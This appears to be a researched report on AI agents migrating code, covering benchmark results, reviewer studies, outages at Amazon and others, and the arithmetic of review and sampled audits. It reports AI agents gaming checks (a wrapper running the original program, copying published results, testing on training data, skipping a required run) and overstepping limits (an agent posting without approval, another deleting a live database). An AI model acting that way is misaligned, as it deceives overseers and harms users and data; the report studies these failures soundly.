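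An agent can also score highly without migrating the program. In a pilot, before the instructions ruled out shortcuts, one agent passed 99.5% of the tests on ten programs, but for five of them it had written a wrapper that ran the original program. Li and colleagues work for Modelcode AI, a company that sells code modernisation, so they may benefit if general-purpose agents look inadequate. However, they published the code and tests, so others can check the scores.

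### Passing every test and still being wrong

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between passing tests and behaving correctly. Agents were given 20 open-source projects to move to another language, framework, platform or build tool. The results, from August 2026, cover 520 runs with eight models at various settings.

Scoring had three stages. A model judge first read the old and new code to decide whether the migration had taken place. The new version then had to pass every test in a fixed set that recorded how the original behaved, with more than 130,000 checks across the 20 projects. Finally, six other agents had an hour each to search for a difference between the two versions. To reject a migration, an agent had to supply a test that the original passed and the new version failed.

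| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Not migrated, failed a fixed test | 150 |
| Not migrated, passed every fixed test | 30 |
| Migrated, failed a fixed test | 252 |
| Migrated, passed every fixed test, but an agent found a difference | 60 |
| Migrated, passed every fixed test, and no agent found a difference | 28 |

Someone relying on the fixed tests alone would have accepted 118 runs, but only 28 of those (24%) passed the other two stages. The agents found hidden differences in 68% of the 88 runs that had both migrated and passed the tests. These runs were repeated attempts at the same 20 projects, so the percentage could be quite different for other software.

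Not every difference would matter to a company. In one project, a request with an extra space in its header went to the wrong part of the program. In another, the new version no longer recognised a date written with a comma in place of a decimal point. A company that controls every program that sends these requests or dates might never encounter either problem. Other differences would be hard to ignore. Four models failed only one of 21,769 checks on a web application, but that failure broke existing bookmarks.

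The build-tool migrations are relevant to Bloomberg's C++ campaign. They passed the fixed tests more often than any other kind, but the searching agents found differences in 28 of the 34 that passed. A change of build tool can alter the package that users install without changing the program's own code. But there were only three such projects, and Bloomberg may not need its packages to match in every detail.

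On average, three of the six agents in the search found a difference in each of the 60 faulty migrations, so a single agent added as an extra reviewer would have caught only about half of them. Most of the agents had different areas to examine, which probably made the group more effective than six agents with the same instructions.

### The newest scores

Claude Opus 5 did best in Hong and colleagues' tests. At its most successful setting, five of its 20 migrations (25%) passed every stage. Its published score was higher, at 47.0 out of 100, because a migration earned partial credit for each agent that failed to find a difference.

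The same model did better in *XStack* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark in which agents tried to move 20 machine-learning projects from PyTorch to JAX, the library Google is moving YouTube's models to. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 15 and GPT-5.6-sol on nine. The researchers used only projects whose published results they could confirm, so the 20 were not a random sample. Even if they had been, a score of 15 would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 51% to 91%.

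To succeed, a migrated project had to train a model on a fresh machine and reach a target based on the original project's results. Two AI judges then checked whether it had reached the target honestly. They rejected 56 of the 102 results that had met the target. At least 21 of these rejections were for breaking a rule about which code the agent could change, so not all 56 results were wrong. But one agent had written the published result into its output beside its own, and another had tested its model on the training data.

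Cai and colleagues found that the better agent, Claude Opus 5, ran the experiment to the end and compared its result with the published one before submitting its code. On one project, GPT-5.6-sol estimated that the full run would take a few hours and submitted its work without doing the run. A migration driver could require a full run whichever model it uses.

Scores that depend on a model judge are less certain than they look. *Evaluating Agent Skills for Version-Specific Plugin Migration* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined an agent's advice on updating plugins, which are add-ons to a larger program. One answer proposed a security check to keep file access inside a particular folder. The check accepted `..`, which means the folder above, but the judge gave it full credit. The estimated benefit of giving the agent a migration guide was 4.9 points out of 100 with the original judge, and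 6.1 and 10.6 points when two other models graded the same 64 answers.

### Why a second run helps, and a fourth hardly does

An agent can make different edits each time it runs, so repeating a migration may find changes that an earlier attempt missed. In *What a Diff Makes*, Rosenfeld, Kerr and Lundin (2025) tested this on a program that simulates the spread of typhoid. A new version of a library the program uses had introduced units of time, so values once written as plain numbers might now need a unit such as days or years.

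The finished migration contained 220 changes. The tool's first run found the right place for 144 of them, and its second run for 140. Together, the two runs found the right place for 176, or 80%.

The second run therefore added 32 places, fewer than the 48 or so expected if every change had been equally hard to find and the runs had been independent. It found 75% of the places that the first run had found but only 42% of those that the first run had missed. Some changes were consistently harder for the tool to find than others.

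The count of changes that exactly matched the finished version levelled off quickly. A simple model reproduces the pattern. It assumes that the tool always gets 37 changes right, has a 70% chance on each run of getting another 95 right, and never gets the remaining 88. After *k* runs, the expected number correct at least once is:

37 + 95 × (1 − 0.3ᵏ)

| Runs combined | Exact matches found | Simple model |
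|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 104 |
| 2 | 124 | 123 |
| 3 | 130 | 129 |
| 4 | 131 | 131 |

Other assumptions could fit four numbers as well, but any explanation has to include many changes that repeated runs do not fix. Under the assumptions used here, a fifth run would fix less than one more change. The other 88 would need better instructions, a better AI model or a person.

Some of those 88 may have been correct, because a difference in spacing or comments was enough to prevent an exact match. But the comparison also favoured the tool in one way. A maintainer had made the reference version by merging the output of four runs of the same tool and correcting the result, so it probably kept some of the tool's wording.

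The totals also leave out the maintainer's work of combining the runs, which meant keeping the valid edits and discarding the others. Each extra run added more wrong edits to read. Finding most of the changes also did not produce a working program. In separate trials on three projects, no combination of model and method passed more than 2.2 tests on average, partly because one syntax error could make every test fail.

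### Experiments on reviewers

Researchers can measure how well people catch faults by planting known errors in code and counting how many professional reviewers find. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers this way. Claude found all five planted textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years. When reviewers had to know the program's purpose to recognise an error, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the error and the model. One function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known points. In all five reviews of it, Claude missed this error, raised a different concern and declared the code correct.

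Each experiment used only five functions, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often AI reviewers fail in general. Still, the pattern suggests that an AI reviewer could save an owner time on textbook mistakes without replacing the owner's knowledge of the code.

*Better Together?* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2022) describes an older experiment on a task close to migration. Thirty-two software engineers had a fixed time to translate code from Java to Python, both with and without translations from TransCoder, an early model that produced correct code only 30–70% of the time. They made fewer errors with its help, even though many of its translations were faulty.

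The researchers also gave some engineers one translation and others five, of either higher or lower quality. The number of translations affected how the engineers worked more than the quality did. If the four groups were equal in size, each had only eight people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of quality.

Weisz and colleagues observed that, with AI help, engineers translating code shifted from writing it to reviewing it. But they measured the errors in the finished code, not how many of the AI's errors each engineer noticed. An engineer could have avoided an error by spotting it or by rewriting that part of the code without noticing the error. The code was also a standard data structure that most programmers had studied, with no private business rules to discover.

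The library study by Islam and colleagues provides indirect evidence about reviewers, because it had people grade AI-written migrations. Pairs of reviewers independently judged 194 changes but did not agree well enough on which were correct. After they discussed their disagreements and rewrote their guidelines, their agreement on another 114 changes was good (Cohen's kappa of 0.73 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). These reviewers needed shared guidelines even though they could compare each change with the developer's own version. Owners reviewing a new migration have no such version, so they probably need shared guidelines too.

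Two researchers who had not worked on *SWE Refactor Bench* read 156 of its runs and judged whether each was a genuine migration. This required them to check whether the old code was gone, which is easier than finding faults in the new code. They agreed with the model judge on 140 runs, and the judge was stricter in 14 of the 16 disagreements.

None of these studies gives a detection rate for professionals who review AI-written migrations. They also don't show whether that rate varies with the size of the change, an explanation from the agent, a deadline or comments from an AI reviewer.

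A company could measure these effects with its own past migrations. It could take changes that engineers know to be correct, plant realistic faults in some of them, such as Google's unchanged shift of 31, and randomly choose which reviewers see an AI reviewer's comments. If reviewers normally caught 60% of the faults and the comments raised this to 75%, each group would have to review about 150 faulty changes for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. More reviews would be needed if each person reviewed several changes, because one person's results tend to be similar.

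### From the laboratory to the company

Results from ordinary code review should carry over best to migrations when the fault is visible in the edit. A reviewer who can spot a reversed sign in new code can probably spot one in migrated code, and may find it more easily by comparing it with the old line. The results should carry over less well when the old and new lines look equivalent but the two libraries behave differently, because an experienced reviewer who does not know the new library may see nothing suspicious.

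An experiment also has to include many faulty changes to produce enough data, so participants may soon learn to expect them. In a large migration, an owner might read dozens of correct, nearly identical edits before reaching a wrong one. Participants know they are being studied, while an owner may have other work to finish that day.

Field data suggest that attention can fall as automation grows. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and found that, as signs of automation increased, people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests and wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on those they did review. The gap in review rates between AI-written and other pull requests disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Comments may also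 have dropped because the changes contained more routine code.

For these reasons, laboratory detection rates probably overestimate how often reviewers would catch routine faults in a long migration. They could underestimate detection of faults that depend on private knowledge, because a volunteer reading unfamiliar code cannot know that a particular customer still uses the old date format. The code's owner might know, and would also have to repair the damage. To measure the owners' advantage, an experiment would have to give the same faulty changes to owners and to equally experienced engineers from other teams.

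## Faults that pass review and how much checking they justify

Controlled tests can show how many faults reviewers miss, but not how much damage those faults do in live systems. Public evidence of that damage comes mostly from news reports and company statements about outages. Amazon's recent outages are among the best documented, but the company disputes how much AI contributed to them.

### Amazon's outages and new approval rules

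In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon's cloud division AWS what they are spending, briefly failed in one of 39 regions. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, make changes before the outage (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*). An employee told the newspaper that two AI-related outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", according to The Stack.

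Amazon blamed the December outage on a misconfigured role, meaning that somebody had set up access permissions wrongly. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand, and denied that a second incident had affected AWS. The explanations for the outage conflict less than they seem to, because an agent that acts without asking can turn a human error in permissions into an outage. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Kiro's users at Amazon had not always asked colleagues to review the code it wrote.

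Larger failures followed on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. NDTV, summarising a Business Insider report on internal documents, says the site showed wrong delivery times on 2 March, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's AI assistant Q was one of the causes. On 5 March the company lost another 6.3 million orders after somebody deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process.

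An internal Amazon document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document, and that somebody had deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

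Amazon and the press also disagree about what changed afterwards. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a reported rule that senior engineers must sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing it. The documents behind the Business Insider report describe a different policy, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Two people had to review each change to those systems, and engineers had to record it in an approval tool.

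Both could be true, because the reset applied to changes made with or without AI help, while Amazon denied adding requirements for engineers who use AI. A general rule also suits the 5 March outage better, since the known failure there was a skipped approval. Requiring a second reviewer does not help if engineers can still deploy without approval from the first. Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* also lists bypassed authorisation among the causes of the wider series of incidents.

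Outsiders cannot determine how much AI contributed to incidents at Amazon. The company says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that Amazon has released no data that would let anyone check.

### Which failures involved migrations

None of the accounts of Amazon's outages describes a migration, and a March 2026 incident at Meta did not involve one either. A Meta engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The Information reports that the agent posted its advice without approval, and that the incident exposed company and user data to employees not authorised to see it. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data.

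The outages at several American banks in November 2026 have more in common with migrations. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked them, and a failure at the National Security Agency, to botched patches for security flaws. AI had found the flaws, but it is not clear who wrote the patches. As in a migration, engineers had to apply a great many changes they had not asked for. Bank of America alone had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors patching flaws that one AI model had exposed.

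Two of the known failures came from migrations or similar work. One was Spotify's library upgrade, though the company has not said whether an agent or a script made the change. The other was Bun's move to Rust, in which AI wrote the code and 19 regressions got past the tests and the AI reviewers. Neither company reported losses on Amazon's scale, but this is only mildly reassuring because companies rarely publish the causes of their outages.

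*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of 300 engineering leaders surveyed had seen at least one incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in six months. Undo, which sells debugging software, commissioned the survey. The result doesn't show that AI-written code is less safe, because a company that uses AI for most of its code would have some AI-linked incidents even if that code were safer than its engineers' own. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) cites records from 22,000 developers in which changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%, but notes that the data do not connect those changes to later failures.

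### How one instruction repeats a fault

Because every file in a migration gets the same instruction, one mistake in it can affect all the files that contain a particular pattern.

Bun's migration used one guide to translate 1,448 files. Sumner spent about three hours working out the guide with Claude and had other copies of the model check it for errors. The agents then translated three files as a trial. If the guide had mishandled a pattern found in 5% of the files, the error would have affected about 72 of them, but a trial of three random files would have had an 86% chance (0.95³) of including none of those. A trial works better if the driver picks files that differ as much as possible.

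A small trial can also miss problems that appear only at full scale. About two minutes into the full run, the agents began to interfere with one another because they shared one copy of the code and some ran commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted work. Sumner added an instruction banning those commands, which fixed the problem for every agent at once.

A faulty instruction is much harder to fix after the merge, because the company may have to find every affected file and persuade each file's owner to accept a second change, possibly during an outage.

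### When a review is worth its cost

A simple calculation helps to decide which changes a person should read. Reviewing a change pays when

p × d × H > c

where *p* is the chance that the change still has a fault after the automatic checks, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches it, *H* is the cost if it escapes, and *c* is the cost of the review. Costs can be in hours of work, with lost sales and other damage converted to hours.

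Suppose that 2% of the changes have a fault, a reviewer catches half of the faults, and each review takes half an hour. If an escaped fault leads to 40 hours of work, a review saves 0.4 hours on average, which is less than the time it takes. If an escaped fault leads to 400 hours of work, a review saves 4 hours on average and is clearly worth doing. Review breaks even when an escaped fault leads to 50 hours of work.

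A second reviewer adds less than the first. If their mistakes are independent, the second catches half of the faults the first missed, which raises *d* from 50% to 75%.

| Cost of an escaped fault | Saved by the first reviewer | Also saved by the second | Worth doing at 0.5 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 0.4 hours | 0.2 hours | Neither |
| 80 hours | 0.8 hours | 0.4 hours | First only |
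| 400 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours | Both |

Based on these figures, Amazon's two-reviewer requirement makes sense for systems where a failure can lose millions of orders, but it would waste time on an internal tool that a few people use.

All the inputs are uncertain. No study has measured *d* for professionals reviewing AI-written migrations. *H* is even harder to estimate, because a few disasters can dominate the average. If 99 out of 100 faults waste 10 hours each and the other wastes 10,000, the average is about 110 hours. Review then saves more time than it takes, even though it would not for 99% of the faults. An engineer who estimates *H* from everyday experience would probably set it much too low.

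Any harm from waiting counts against more review. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams cannot always test every security update fully, because attackers may exploit a known flaw in the meantime. A week's delay in replacing an old date library usually does no such harm, so teams can often take longer to check migrations than urgent patches.

For very large migrations, it also matters how *c* compares with the price of the AI's work. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely puts the cost of Bun's translation at $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Reading all the new code would have taken about 1,000 hours. If an engineer's hour costs $100, that would have added $100,000, or about 60%. Gergely argues that such a migration needs an extremely robust set of tests and a motivated engineer who knows the code well. Both keep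 *p* low enough to make partial reading reasonable.

### Shared faults make the first reviews more valuable

The calculation so far treats each change separately. Suppose instead that there is a 2% chance that the instruction mishandles one type of code, which appears in 50 changes. The average is still one fault for every 50 changes, but now either all 50 are wrong or none is.

An escaped fault still takes 40 hours to deal with in each place, so a fault shared by the whole group of 50 changes could take 2,000 hours. A reviewer who finds the fault in one change can alert the driver, who then corrects the other 49. The first review therefore saves 20 hours on average (0.02 × 0.5 × 2,000) instead of 0.4. A second person who reads another change saves about 10 hours, and each later review saves about half as much as the one before. The sixth review is the last to save more time than it takes,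 at roughly 0.6 hours, since the seventh saves only 0.3.

The driver should therefore have people read several changes of each type before sending out the rest. This works only if the reviewers tell the driver what they find. If an owner fixes one copy without reporting the fault, the other 49 remain wrong. Six reviews are also less likely to catch a fault than the calculation suggests if most reviewers tend to overlook it, because their mistakes are then not independent.

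### Auditing a random sample

When a company cannot read every change, it can check a random sample and estimate how many faults remain. Suppose auditors check 300 of 5,000 changes and find no faults. If 1% of the changes were faulty, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. When a sample contains no faults, dividing three by the number of changes checked gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

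A rate of 1% would still mean 50 faulty changes among the 5,000. Finding one fault in the sample instead of none would raise the limit to about 1.6%. To show that fewer than one change in 1,000 was faulty, the auditors would need a fault-free sample of around 2,250 changes, nearly half of the total.

With *p* at the audit's upper limit of 1% and the other figures unchanged, reading the remaining changes saves time only if an escaped fault would take more than 100 hours to deal with. At half an hour per change, the audit takes 150 hours and a full review takes 2,500.

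The overall limit can hold even if every change to one type of code is wrong. Suppose the 5,000 changes fall into 60 types, and the model got all 40 changes of one type wrong. A random sample of 300 would have about an 8% chance of including none of them. If the auditors instead checked five changes of each type, they would still check 300 and would be certain to see five of the faulty ones. The archetypes Bloomberg used to sort its repositories would be a natural way to divide such an audit.

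Five clean changes are weak evidence about occasional faults, however. A type with a fault rate of about 45% would still produce five clean changes 5% of the time. Large or critical types need bigger samples. The auditors must also choose changes at random within each type, because using those that willing teams have already checked would probably make the results look too good.

All of these limits hold only if auditors recognise every fault they see. If they notice only half, a clean sample of 300 limits the true rate to about 2%, or 100 faulty changes. If they cannot recognise a certain kind of fault, the sample sets no limit on how common it is. Any number of auditors could read the unchanged shift of 31 in Google's toy-shop example without realising that it was wrong.

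A company could estimate the detection rate by mixing known faults into the sample. If auditors found 12 of 20 planted faults, the estimate would be 60% and the limit would rise from 1% to about 1.7%. With only 20 planted faults, though, the true detection rate could be as low as 36%, which would put the limit near 3%. The planted faults would also have to resemble the ones the model makes.

Auditors can be more thorough than ordinary reviewers because they check fewer changes. Checking 300 changes for two hours each takes 600 hours, about a quarter of the time it would take to review all 5,000 for half an hour each. In two hours, an auditor could run the old and new versions on the same data or ask the owner about an unusual rule.

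### Where to spend the effort

The main ways of reducing harm from faults act on different parts of the calculation.

| Measure | Main effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More tests before review | Lowers *p* | The remaining faults may be harder to see, which lowers *d* |
| Smaller changes | Lowers *c* for each change and may raise *d* | There are more changes to track and approve |
| Full review | Applies *d* to every change | Costs *c* every time |
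| Sampling | Avoids most of the total review cost and helps to estimate *p* | Faults in unread changes can escape |
| Staged rollout | Lowers *H* | Takes longer and works only for faults that show |

Tests are often the best place to start in a migration, because engineers write a test once and can run it on every change. Suppose 5,000 changes have a fault rate of 2%, or about 100 faults, and a full review takes 2,500 hours and catches half of them. If catching a fault saves 40 hours of work, the review saves 2,000 hours, 500 fewer than it takes. New tests might catch the same 50 faults with 100 hours of work if most of the faults share a few causes, but probably not if they have 50 different causes.

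Smaller changes help most when a reviewer would otherwise skim. They also make it easier to undo one faulty edit without losing the good ones around it, which lowers *H*. A weekly cap on output, like the one in Google's JUnit migration, gives reviewers time to read, which keeps *d* from falling.

Staged rollout can make review unnecessary. If a fault would take 400 hours of work to deal with, but a release to 10% of users exposes it first, the work might fall to 40 hours. A half-hour review then saves only 0.4 hours and is no longer worthwhile. But if the first stage exposes only 80% of faults, the average is 112 hours (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 400), and the review is still worthwhile. A company needs to know which faults its rollout can detect before relying on it instead of review.

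Google Cloud's worldwide outage in June 2025, which has no known link to AI, shows how a fault can affect every region. According to Google's incident report, quoted by Willison, the faulty code was already in each region when a policy entry with blank fields was added. Google's databases copied the entry around the world within seconds, and the software crashed everywhere. The code had no feature flag that would have let engineers turn it on gradually. Releasing migrated code in stages is similarly weak protection if the data that triggers the fault arrives everywhere at once.

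A fault can also go unnoticed until long after the rollout. Roda's *When nobody checks the work* describes a worldwide failure of Microsoft's office services in November 2026. An earlier network upgrade had introduced the fault, and a later change exposed it. Microsoft says that AI agents were not involved. The monthly report in the Bloomberg example could likewise fail weeks after everyone had stopped watching.

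Staged rollout also helps little when the damage is hard to reverse. Nolan describes how a developer, Alexey Grigorev, let a coding agent prepare and carry out changes to a website's setup. The agent mistook the live system for duplicates and deleted it, along with a database holding years of course material. AWS support helped restore the data. A tested backup would lower *H* in such cases, and requiring a person to approve deletions would lower the chance of needing the backup.

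Some of the risk can fall on early users. Prisma, which runs other companies' programs, launched a public test of its service on the Rust version of Bun before that version's general release. It chose the new version based on test results. Such early use can expose faults that a test suite misses, but Bun should then include the harm to Prisma's customers when calculating *H*.

### When a second approver is compulsory

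Some companies must have a second person approve a change even if the calculation shows that the review is not worth its cost. This requirement, which auditors call separation of duties, is meant to stop one person from both making a change and putting it into use.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. The act does not mention code review, but auditors commonly check that a developer cannot change a system that supplies data to the accounts without another person's approval. The payment-card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, is more specific. If a company relies on manual code review, version 4 requires a reviewer who did not write the code and who knows how to write secure code, and management must approve the change before release.

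These rules guard against fraud as well as mistakes, but the simple calculation leaves fraud out. An engineer who wants to divert payments can write code that passes every test and behaves normally during a staged rollout. Better tests therefore lower the chance of an accidental fault much more than the chance of a deliberate one.

AI makes it less obvious who counts as the second person. The migration driver chose the instructions and started the model, so it is reasonable to treat the driver as the author. Self-approval, which Spotify allows some drivers, would then break a separation-of-duties rule on any system the rule covers. An AI reviewer might not solve the problem, because the driver might control its instructions too. The Stack noticed a similar gap in AWS's new peer-review requirement, which did not specify who counted as a peer or whether the requirement covered access by agents.

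The second approver does not always have to be the code's owner. A central approver who is independent of the driver could satisfy many of the rules requiring a second approver for a whole migration, and the repository's software can block any merge that lacks that approval. This block would prevent the kind of shortcut that led to Amazon's outage on 5 March.

A company can meet the approval rule and still miss faults. One person spending two minutes on each change could approve 5,000 in about 170 hours, and an auditor looking for missing approvals would find none. Two minutes is too short to test most AI-written changes properly, so a company that approves changes this quickly still needs to audit a sample more closely, or roll the changes out in a way that can catch what the approver missed.
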